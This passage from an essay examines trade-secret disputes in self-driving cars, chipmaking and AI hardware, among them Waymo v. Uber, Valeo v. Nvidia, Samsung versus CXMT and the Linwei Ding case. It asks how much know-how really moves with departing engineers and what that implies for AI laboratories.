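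The trial opened on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled four days later, before any verdict. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $244.8 million at a company valuation of $72 billion, according to Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018). Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, although the lawsuit had covered only hardware. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, had originally wanted $1.86 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2018) and settled for about 13% of that. Quinn's *Uber to Pay Waymo $245 million to Settle Dispute* (2018) quotes a statement by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who said he did not believe that any secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used any.

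Federal prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, and in August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (2020) identifies the stolen secret as a weekly document tracking the project's status, not a lidar design. Levandowski admitted that he downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber. He did not admit that Uber used it, and the crime did not require Uber to have done so. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of the sentence.

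### Did Uber gain from it?

The matching lidar details are the best public evidence that Uber gained something. If Waymo spent months finding the right diode position, copying it could have saved Uber months on that part. Uber may have gained in software too. In November 2019, it told investors that an independent expert had made adverse findings about certain functions in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign those functions or pay Waymo for a license. Uber did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how much they mattered.

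Whatever Uber gained, it did not take the lead in self-driving cars. In August 2020, Gizmodo described Uber's program as reportedly lagging behind Waymo's and Lyft's. That December, Uber handed the program to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and in some of those cities people book the rides through Uber's app.

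This fits the limited-value view, but other things also held Uber back. It lost the head of its program during the lawsuit, and it stopped testing for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Lidar is also only one part of a self-driving car. A better sensor would not have given Uber the software to interpret its data or Waymo's years of test driving. One star engineer and 14,000 files were not enough for Uber to catch up, but the case cannot establish how far behind it would have been without them.

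### Engineers bound for Chinese companies

Prosecutors have charged three engineers from Apple's secret car project, which the company abandoned in 2024. Xiaolang Zhang resigned in April 2018, saying that he wanted to be near his sick mother in China and would take a job at XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Agents arrested him that July at San Jose airport. He had taken circuit-board schematics, as well as circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. Fortune (2022) reported that security cameras had recorded him taking the hardware.

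Zhang pleaded guilty to one count. In February 2024 the judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and $146,984 in restitution, according to the *Criminal Minutes* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The sentence was short partly because the government asked for a reduction under a rule for defendants who help investigators. He also had to give up confidential documents and notebooks he had kept from Marvell, a chip designer. XPeng said it had "no correlation with this case", according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Nothing in the public record shows that XPeng received or used anything from Apple.

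In January 2019, a colleague saw Jizhong Chen taking photographs inside the project's secure work space, according to the criminal complaint described in Bloomberg's *Second China-Bound Apple Car Worker Charged With Data Theft*. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, where he had applied to a self-driving car company. Prosecutors allege that he took more than 2,000 files. NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* reported that he pleaded not guilty and that the case was still pending in early 2024. The third engineer, Weibao Wang, fled to China soon after agents searched his home in 2018. The six charges against him, announced in 2023, remain unproven, and a court is unlikely to try him unless he returns.

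Tesla's dispute with Guangzhi Cao also involved XPeng, which he joined in January 2019 after working on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla alleged that he had copied more than 300,000 files to a personal cloud account. Cao admitted uploading source code but denied passing any of it on. He settled with Tesla in April 2021 and paid an undisclosed sum. Tesla did not sue XPeng, which denied wrongdoing. XPeng went on to sell cars with its own driver-assistance software, but no court has traced any of it to Tesla or Apple.

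These cases are better evidence of attempted transfers than of completed ones. Zhang and Chen were arrested before they could fly out, so the public record cannot show how a Chinese employer would have used their files. Prosecutors did not need to establish this, because taking a trade secret with the required intent is already a crime.

### Start-ups founded or staffed by former employees

Tesla sued Zoox, a start-up designing robotaxis, and four former Tesla employees in 2019. In 2020 Zoox acknowledged that some of its new hires had held Tesla documents on shipping, receiving and warehouse procedures when they joined, and it paid Tesla an undisclosed amount. Copying a good warehouse procedure can save a growing company time, but the documents at issue had nothing to do with self-driving technology, so the case provides little evidence about how technical capabilities spread.

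The allegations in WeRide's lawsuit were far more serious. WeRide, a self-driving company that operates in California and China, removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. It alleged that Wang then founded a competitor, AllRide, and recruited WeRide's head of hardware, Kun Huang. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2020) describes forensic evidence that Huang opened WeRide's source code on July 24, 2018, while he still worked there, and logged in to an AllRide account a few hours later. On August 7 he erased one company laptop and deleted files from another.

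On October 22, AllRide, then about four months old, showed a video at a recruiting event. According to WeRide, the video showed a car driving without a safety driver, stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass slower traffic. In March 2019, a judge found that WeRide was likely to win its case and barred AllRide and Huang from using WeRide's alleged secrets.

AllRide's speed is suspicious, but it does not prove copying. Wang and Huang had helped run a company that built such a car, and people can often do something faster the second time. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have had to read AllRide's records from August to October 2018, when it developed the technology in the video. Huang had asked his engineers for weekly reports naming the code files they worked on, and those reports would have been ideal evidence.

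AllRide had destroyed emails by setting its server to delete everything older than 90 days. It left that setting on after WeRide sued and even after the judge ordered it to preserve evidence. For 15 key people, AllRide could collect at most 582 emails a month from July 2018 to February 2019, compared with between 4,116 and 8,328 a month from March to August 2019.

The judge ruled for WeRide and against AllRide, Wang and Huang by default as a penalty for destroying evidence, so there was no trial on whether AllRide had used WeRide's code. The parties then settled on confidential terms, as Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020) describes.

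### Valeo v. Nvidia

Valeo, a French supplier of car parts, and the chipmaker Nvidia were both working on parking technology for Mercedes-Benz when a Valeo engineer, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, moved to Nvidia in 2021. He took Valeo's source code with him. Valeo put the amount at "tens of thousands" of files and six gigabytes of code, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for 'stealing' trade secrets from German arm of Valeo* (2023). In 2022 he shared his screen on a video call with his former colleagues, and Valeo said they recognized their own code on it.

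German police searched his home that May and found Valeo source code on his laptop and confidential Valeo documents pinned to the walls around his desk. In September 2023 a German court convicted him of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing Valeo's secrets. This is the only one of these cases in which a court convicted an engineer of using what he took as well as taking it.

Establishing whether Nvidia benefited was much harder. Nvidia suspended Moniruzzaman after the search and said it had removed everything he had added to its software. Valeo sued Nvidia twice in Germany without success. One court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed any of its secrets, and Valeo withdrew the other claims after a neutral expert reported. Valeo then sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August 2025, Judge Noël Wise decided in *Valeo Schalter und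 Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025) which claims a jury should hear.

Wise let four of the disputed secrets go forward on circumstantial evidence. Nvidia had kept old versions of its software containing Moniruzzaman's work, and the engineer in charge of removing that work had learned about Valeo's code from him. Some functions in Nvidia's software resembled Valeo's. Nvidia's parking system had also improved from "disaster" failures in March 2023 to much better results in June, which Valeo considered too fast to be honest progress. The speed of the improvement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nvidia had locked Moniruzzaman out ten months before the failures. The improvement could have come from his old code or from engineers fixing a product that had just failed badly.

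Wise also noted that a company can misuse a secret without copying it, for example by using it as a starting point or learning from it "what pitfalls to avoid". On that reading, the law would cover Ruth's knowledge of failed experiments, if anyone could prove she had used it.

A second Valeo engineer, Mohamed Elamir, joined Nvidia in 2023. He had once emailed himself a Valeo document for his doctoral thesis, but he swore that he had not opened it or any other Valeo material since leaving. Valeo argued that he must have disclosed secrets anyway, given the work he did at Nvidia. Nvidia called one of the claims speculation that he had memorized a secret years earlier. Elamir testified that his code did only basic things that "anyone working on this problem" would have done. Wise rejected every claim that depended on Elamir. California courts do not accept the argument that an engineer in a similar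 job must inevitably use a former employer's secrets.

Nvidia and Valeo settled in December 2025, a month before the trial was due to begin, so no jury decided whether Nvidia had used Valeo's code. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reported that the companies gave no details of the settlement.

### Files and heads

| Case | Form of knowledge | Proof of use by the new employer | Observed benefit |
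|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | 14,000 files, plus Levandowski's memory | Matching design details; settled before a verdict | Perhaps months saved on lidar; program later fell behind |
| Apple: Zhang | Schematics, circuit boards, a server | None public | None known |
| Apple: Chen and Wang | Files and photographs (alleged) | None public | None known |
| Tesla v. Cao | Source code | None public; Cao denied sharing it | None shown |
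| Tesla v. Zoox | Warehouse documents | Zoox admitted only that new hires had them | None shown |
| WeRide v. Huang | Source code (alleged) | Default ruling after AllRide destroyed evidence | Working car in about four months, cause disputed |
| Valeo v. Nvidia: Moniruzzaman | Source code and documents | Enough for a jury to consider; settled | Fast progress in 2023, cause disputed |
| Valeo v. Nvidia: Elamir | Mostly memory | Judge rejected the claims | None shown |

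Every case that made progress began with a copied file or a stolen object, partly because copies are what employers can detect and sue over. The two Valeo engineers make a better comparison, since they came from the same company, joined the same competitor and faced the same judge. Most of the claims based on copied code survived, while all the claims based on what Elamir knew failed. The outcomes differed because of what Valeo could prove, so they do not show which man taught Nvidia more.

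Files also preserve details that people forget. An experienced lidar engineer will remember that diode placement matters and roughly which placements work, but may need a drawing for the exact specification. Courts protect the exact specification and leave the engineer free to use the general understanding. Chris Urmson, for example, led Google's self-driving project before he co-founded Aurora. He must have learned a great deal about which approaches failed, and Google did not sue him. If that kind of understanding is worth more than the drawings, most of the value moved between these companies lawfully and left no evidence for a court.

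For the same reason, a failure to prove use tells us little about whether anyone learned anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new employers in such disputes really use what an engineer brought, and that the old employer can prove it in only one in five of those cases. Suppose too that nobody ever proves a use that did not happen. Among cases without proof, the share with real use is then

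(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The absence of proof has lowered the estimate only from 50% to 44%, because employers often can't prove use even when it happened. Uber's server searches missed anything Levandowski might have read at home, AllRide deleted its engineers' reports, and Nvidia settled before a jury could compare the two companies' code.

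## Evidence from chipmaking

Outsiders can cut open a finished chip and use the right microscope to see how its maker built it, so they can check whether a chipmaker's technology changed after it hired someone. They could not do this with Uber's or Nvidia's software. For decades, engineers have carried know-how from leading chipmakers to slower ones, and some of those slower chipmakers went on to make chips they could not make before. These cases are the strongest evidence that a capability can move with senior people, but the companies that benefited also had billions of dollars, thousands of engineers and the right machines.

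### Why a recipe depends on experience

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, one layer at a time. For a typical layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material, and clean and measure the result. A process recipe lists these steps in order, with the machine and settings for each. A single etching step requires settings for gas mixture, pressure, temperature, power and duration.

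With hundreds of steps, small errors add up. Suppose a process has 600 steps and each one ruins one chip in a thousand. The share of chips that survive, known as the yield, is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If each step ruins one chip in 200 instead, the yield is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A company with a 5% yield can show a working sample, but it will probably lose money on every chip it sells.

The steps also affect each other. An etch that goes slightly too deep may do no harm until a heating step weeks later. Among 600 steps there are 179,700 possible pairs, too many to test. Engineers learn which pairs matter by running wafers, and a wafer can take around three months to pass through the factory. A team that waited for each result before trying the next idea would get about four attempts a year. An engineer who can look at a defect and guess which step caused it is therefore very valuable.

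Even a chipmaking recipe that lists every setting leaves things out, because two machines of the same model can behave differently. Intel found it so hard to move processes between its own factories that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new plant matches the original down to details such as pipework. A competitor with only the list of settings would therefore have a lot of work to do.

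Chipmakers name each generation of technology by a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The length no longer matches the size of any particular part of a chip, but a smaller number means a newer generation.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC and Samsung

Liang Mong-song has held senior posts at three competing chipmakers. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Chenming Hu, whose group later developed the FinFET, a transistor with an upright fin that wastes less current than a flat one. In 1992 he joined TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and became one of its leading research managers. He left in February 2009, bound by a two-year noncompete agreement.

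He then taught at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, which has close ties to Samsung. In July 2011, five months after the noncompete ended, he took a senior job in Samsung's chip business. TSMC sued him in Taiwan later that year, alleging that he had passed its secrets to Samsung and started helping the company before he officially joined.

In 2014, Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court ordered Liang not to use or disclose TSMC's secrets or reveal information about its research staff. It also barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his noncompete had expired more than three years earlier. The Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. Taiwanese law allows courts to block likely disclosures of secrets as well as proven ones, so TSMC did not have to show that Samsung had used a particular secret in a particular chip. A California court would probably have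 refused the employment ban, since courts there reject that reasoning, as one did in Valeo's suit against Nvidia. The case was civil, and no court convicted Liang of a crime.

The ban had only four months left when the Supreme Court ruled, and Samsung's technology had already advanced. By early 2015, Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometer FinFET chips, some months before TSMC mass-produced its comparable 16-nanometer chips. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, had warned investors in 2014 that a competitor would take the larger share of that generation in its first year. Apple split the order for its 2015 iPhone processor between the two companies.

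TSMC's evidence included an expert comparison of the two companies' chips, which Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine* described in 2015. The chips looked quite different at 65 nanometers, but the differences shrank over the next generations, and at 28 nanometers several important structures looked alike. The experts expected the FinFET chips to be so similar that structure alone might not show which company had made one.

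This fits TSMC's allegation, but the resemblance had already begun to grow by 2010, when Samsung's 45-nanometer chips were on sale and a year before it officially hired Liang. Samsung could also take TSMC's chips apart, and companies that face the same physical problem often settle on the same solution. Samsung had belonged for years to a research alliance led by IBM, which was also working on FinFETs. Several other former TSMC engineers joined Samsung, so Liang may not have been the only route if TSMC's know-how did reach it.

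Samsung's lead did not last. Apple gave TSMC its entire order for the next iPhone processor in 2016, while Liang was still at Samsung.

### Liang at SMIC

In October 2017, Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC was struggling with the more demanding version of its 28-nanometer process and had no FinFET chips in production. It began making 14-nanometer FinFETs in volume in late 2019. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a SMIC chip that had been on sale since mid-2021 and found that it was a 7-nanometer design.

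In a resignation letter that Chinese media published in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometers in about three years, and that this would normally take a company ten years or more. He ultimately stayed at SMIC.

A comparison with TSMC is less flattering:

| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | SMIC's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
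| 28 nm (before Liang) | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Late 2025, only partly equivalent | More than 5 years |

SMIC was about as far behind TSMC at 14 nanometers as it had been before Liang came. The gap narrowed by a year at 7 nanometers and then widened by more than that. Keeping pace was still an achievement, because each generation is harder than the last. In 2018, two larger and more experienced competitors, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC, gave up trying to go beyond 14 nanometers.

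Equipment explains much of the later delay. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with older lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers, and SMIC owned machines of the same type. For 5-nanometer chips, TSMC relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which can print finer patterns in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC can partly compensate by using repeated exposures on older machines, but this adds steps and lowers the yield. Liang wrote in his letter that work on 5 and 3 nanometers had begun and was waiting for the extreme ultraviolet machines.

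SMIC also had money and other sources of knowledge. In 2018, two state-backed funds agreed to put about $1.7 billion into the subsidiary that would make its 14-nanometer chips. SMIC had been developing that process since 2015 with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research center Imec. Their target of 2020 was set before Liang joined, and SMIC beat it by only a few months. SMIC had also hired more than 100 people from TSMC in its early years. In 2009 a California jury found that it had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and it settled for $200 million and a block of its shares. Even with those people and secrets, SMIC did not catch up with TSMC.

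Liang cannot have brought SMIC a TSMC recipe for 14 or 7 nanometers, because he left TSMC before it had one. He may have remembered details from Samsung, but much of his value must have come from knowing how to run a development program, which problems to attack first, and which results to distrust. No court would stop Ruth from using this kind of knowledge. TechInsights thought SMIC's 7-nanometer design looked like a close copy of TSMC's. If it was a copy, SMIC probably got the details another way, such as from more recent hires or by taking TSMC's chips apart.

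Two companies made rapid progress after hiring Liang, which is less likely to be a coincidence than if only one had. But companies recruit someone like him when they have already decided to spend heavily on catching up, so they would have made some of that progress without him. A reasonable reading is that he saved SMIC a year or more on problems it had the money and machines to solve, but could do much less once it lacked the machines.

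### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

The South Korean prosecutions concern something closer to Ruth's hyperparameter schedule, a written list of settings. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing an 18-nanometer process for making DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. In 2016 it became the first company to have such a process. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was founded in the Chinese city of Hefei that year.

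Prosecutors say CXMT had a timetable for catching up, called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* (2026), the timetable called for CXMT to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development by July 2017 and start production in August 2018.

Prosecutors say that in September 2016 a process engineer surnamed Park, who was about to join CXMT, copied some 600 steps of a Samsung chipmaking recipe by hand onto 12 notebook pages. The notes covered temperatures, chemical ratios and timing, and took several days to copy, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. Samsung's safeguards against downloads and cameras could not prevent copying by hand. Park has not stood trial and is believed to be in China. Interpol has issued a notice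 seeking his arrest.

The most detailed inside account comes from a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who had worked at the company for 28 years and estimated factory equipment costs. In April 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison for his part in the leak. He had denied everything at trial but confessed on appeal. Chae (2026), in *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's"), relays his testimony that CXMT's first 18-nanometer recipe was poor. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps and hardly changed their order again.

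Jeon said CXMT's spending made him certain the recipe was Samsung's. In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment all at once, which he testified no company would do without a recipe it knew would work. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* (2026) quotes him as telling the court that CXMT had no research facilities when it started and never meant to develop the technology itself.

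Jeon's testimony is useful but needs care. He wants a shorter sentence, so he has a reason to tell the court what it has already found. He also bought equipment rather than designing processes, so he was partly inferring the recipe's origin from a purchase. Most of the other defendants say instead that they did not know anyone had brought in a stolen recipe, and that former Samsung engineers built the process by pooling their experience and memories.

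If Jeon is right, a group of experienced engineers tried to rebuild the process from memory and did badly until someone supplied the exact numbers. An employer that protected its written details would then keep much of its advantage, even if many people left. If the other defendants are right, enough former colleagues working together can rebuild a process that none of them copied. Controls on files would not have protected Samsung in that case, and a court would find it much harder to decide who had done something wrong.

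Investigators found the leak by luck in 2022, when they searched a server for a different case involving chipmaking equipment and found a slide file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Chae reports that Park later complained to Jeon that he had told people not to take photographs. Without the photographs, investigators might never have discovered the handwritten copy, and CXMT would appear to have simply learned fast.

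The cases are ongoing. An appeal court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager who was CXMT's first head of development, to six years in prison and fined him 200 million won. In February 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on whether he had acquired, used and passed on the secrets. Prosecutors charged another ten people, including Jeon, in 2025. They allege that CXMT paid some of them three to five times their Samsung salaries and, according to fnnews, that it used a fake fertilizer company to get around Samsung's limits on joining competitors.

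### What CXMT gained

Prosecutors argue that the recipe let CXMT skip much of the trial and error that a new DRAM process normally requires, TechSpot reports. In 2023, CXMT became the first Chinese company, and the fourth in the world, to mass-produce 18-nanometer DRAM. The authorities also claim that the leak helped China prepare to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips depend on, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. Prosecutors estimate that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) of revenue in 2024 alone, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*.

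That estimate is roughly three times what Samsung spent on developing the process. It would be the cost of the leak only if CXMT could not have taken those sales without it, which is doubtful. CXMT had the support of the Chinese market and a great deal of state money. Its chief executive said in 2019 that it had built on millions of documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda was still far from 18 nanometers when it failed, so its documents cannot account for the whole recipe, but they would have given CXMT a legitimate starting point.

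The dates also suggest that a recipe helps less than the prosecutors imply. Project Hefei's target date for production was August 2018, but mass production of 18-nanometer DRAM began five years later. CXMT allegedly had Samsung's exact settings, a group of engineers from Samsung and more than $1 billion of equipment, yet it needed seven years from the time Park copied his notes to reach mass production.

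CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. *중 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean report on the company's newest prototype, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 118.7 billion yuan, seven times the figure a year earlier. Yet only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips, a type of high-bandwidth memory, work when they come off the line, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. Whatever CXMT took in 2016, it has had to learn how to make later products largely on its own and is still doing so.

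### Drawing on people still inside

Liang and Park took what they knew or had copied by the day they left, but Chen Li-ming kept collecting information after he left TSMC, where he had been an engineer working on yield. He moved to a marketing job at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential data about how etching machines performed in TSMC's new 2-nanometer process.

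Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to choose more of its machines for that process. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Chen photographed the data so that his employer could evaluate and improve its equipment. TSMC's monitoring eventually detected unusual access to the files, and the company reported it to the authorities in July 2025.

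In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under a law that protects technologies the government considers vital. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) explains that he received the longest sentence because he had committed five separate offenses. He arranged to photograph files four times, and once received files about a process newer than the 2-nanometer one from Chen Wei-chieh, a TSMC engineer who was sentenced to six years. Two others who had helped confessed and obtained TSMC's forgiveness. Wu Ping-chun got three years and Ko Yi-ping got two.

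Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on July 30, 2026, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The lower court had also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise one of the men, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount to TSMC and the government. An employee of the subsidiary who had deleted his photographs was still appealing her own conviction.

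The harm was smaller than the court's sentences might suggest. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had not spread beyond the subsidiary and its parent. The court stressed the risk to Taiwan's industry. Reports of the ruling do not mention any sales order that Tokyo Electron won because of the data.

The method matters more here than the harm. An engineer's own knowledge starts to go out of date the day she leaves, but she can get newer information from friends who stayed. If Ruth could message a former teammate whenever her new employer got stuck, she would not need a good memory, and a year of garden leave would not make her information stale. Her old laboratory could search her devices when she left and find nothing, because the leak would come later and from someone else. A former colleague's request for a favor is also easier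 to agree to because it does not look like spying.

Some engineers leak secrets while applying for a new job, so a company can obtain secrets from a candidate it never hires. In August 2026, Seoul's High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had passed on secrets about image sensors while applying to Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026). The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at the memory maker Nanya with secretly filming confidential information. They allege that he wanted a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*, 2026).

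### Two allegations that no court has settled

In July 2026, Taiwan brought its first prosecution over an alleged attempt to take these protected technologies to China. The accused, a former deputy manager at TSMC, is also surnamed Chen but has no connection to the Tokyo Electron case. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he copied 21 documents and planned with a man from Hong Kong to set up CSMAC, a company in China that would analyze chipmaking materials. ChinaTechNews's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) reports that TSMC recovered all the documents, that the Hong Kong man has died and that prosecutors want a seven-year sentence.

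Sources disagree about how many people face charges. Most accounts, including Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026), mention one, but Chen's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (2026) counts four. The investigation grew out of a wider inquiry into an alleged spy network linked to China's military, according to James's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026). If TSMC did recover everything in time, this was attempted proliferation rather than a completed transfer.

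The other dispute resembles Liang's. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president who had helped bring TSMC's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer processes into mass production, retired in 2025 and joined Intel. TSMC sued him that November. The company cited his noncompete and said there was a "high likelihood" that he had leaked secrets to Intel, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Prosecutors also opened an investigation.

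*Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by July 2026 investigators had searched the executive's homes for computers and storage devices and asked to seize his shares and real estate. Zafar describes the investigation as continuing and reports no charge or judgment against him. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that the company sees no merit in the allegations and that it forbids staff to bring in other companies' secrets.

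Lo had worked at Intel for 18 years before he went to TSMC in 2004. TSMC presumably hired him for what he had learned there, and he has now returned to Intel with what he learned at TSMC. Separating the two companies' contributions to his judgment would be very hard. If his case goes the way Liang's did, a court may not need to separate them, because it can restrict him on the grounds that disclosure is likely.

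### What carries over to AI

A training recipe, like a chip recipe, is a short document that took years of expensive experiments to produce. Both consist of many settings that affect each other, so someone who knows which combinations failed can save a lot of work. Neither is enough without a team that can adapt it to different machines. Ruth's recipe would be about as long as Park's 12 pages, and a laboratory that only watched for downloads would miss it.

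An important difference between chipmaking and AI is the physical plant. An advanced chip factory costs $20 billion or more, takes years to build and suits only a narrow range of processes. Large AI data centers also cost billions, but they can run almost any training recipe, and a company can rent space in one. CXMT had to commit more than $1 billion to equipment before it could use Samsung's settings at scale, whereas an AI laboratory that already has a data center could try Ruth's schedule the same afternoon.

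A leaked result generally saves an AI laboratory less time than it saves a chipmaker, because the laboratory could have found the answer sooner by itself. Ruth knew of 36 changes to the training method that had failed. Testing 36 changes to a chip process one after another, at three months each, would take a competitor nine years. Small AI experiments can finish in days, so at a week each the same number would take about eight months. Companies in both industries run many tests at once, which shortens both figures. However, a recipient can put an AI secret to use before anyone notices the leak. CXMT took seven years, which gave investigators time to find the photographs before mass production began.

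Outsiders also have less to inspect in AI than in chipmaking. TSMC's experts could compare Samsung's transistors with TSMC's own, and TechInsights could identify SMIC's process from a chip on sale to the public. A finished AI model reveals much less about how its developer trained it. AI leaks on the scale of the chip cases could therefore happen without leaving a similar record.

Finally, a few suppliers control what a chipmaker can do with stolen know-how. SMIC could have a perfect recipe for 5-nanometer chips and still be unable to follow it without ASML's machines. AI developers also depend on a small number of chip suppliers, and export controls are meant to exploit that dependence. But suppliers have less control over AI developers, because a laboratory without the best AI chips can often run the same recipe on a larger number of older ones, at greater cost, or rent computing power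 in another country.

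## Evidence from AI laboratories

Outsiders can learn little about a model's training from the finished model, so they have to judge leaks between AI laboratories from court records and from what engineers built after changing employers. The court records cover only a few disputes. The one that has gone furthest, the prosecution of Linwei Ding, concerned secrets about the machines on which Google trains its models. Many other engineers have founded or joined competitors without being sued, and what they built there is better evidence of what people remember from their previous work.

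### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its data centers. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Google splits training among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If the network is slow or the software divides the work badly, expensive chips sit idle.

Ding's files described parts of this system. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up traffic between them. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the charges consisted of model weights. Ding could not run a model with his files, but a recipient with enough chips and engineers might have used the files to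 build a better machine for training its own models.

A former Google engineer moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges rested on 105 of those documents. The Wire China, which covered the trial, counts 2,425 pages of alleged secrets, about 17% of what he copied.

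Ding was also looking for work in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he accepted while keeping his job at Google. That August Rongshu's chairman asked him on WeChat to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library, and then asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He suggested talking about it when he was back in China.

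His answer was partly right, because Ding could lawfully have used his general skill and experience after leaving Google. But he had not left, and a trade secret is still protected when someone has memorized it. If he did give the talk, Google's logs would not have recorded what he said.

### Fourteen guilty verdicts, seven acquittals

For each of the seven categories, prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage, the more serious crime of stealing to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that the documents were not secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, and Google had published some of the information in patents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on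 all 14 counts.

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming in China. Chhabria put off deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from September to December of that year, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and applied to a government program that recruits experts from abroad. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in the autumn. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after those contacts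 began. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as the theft.

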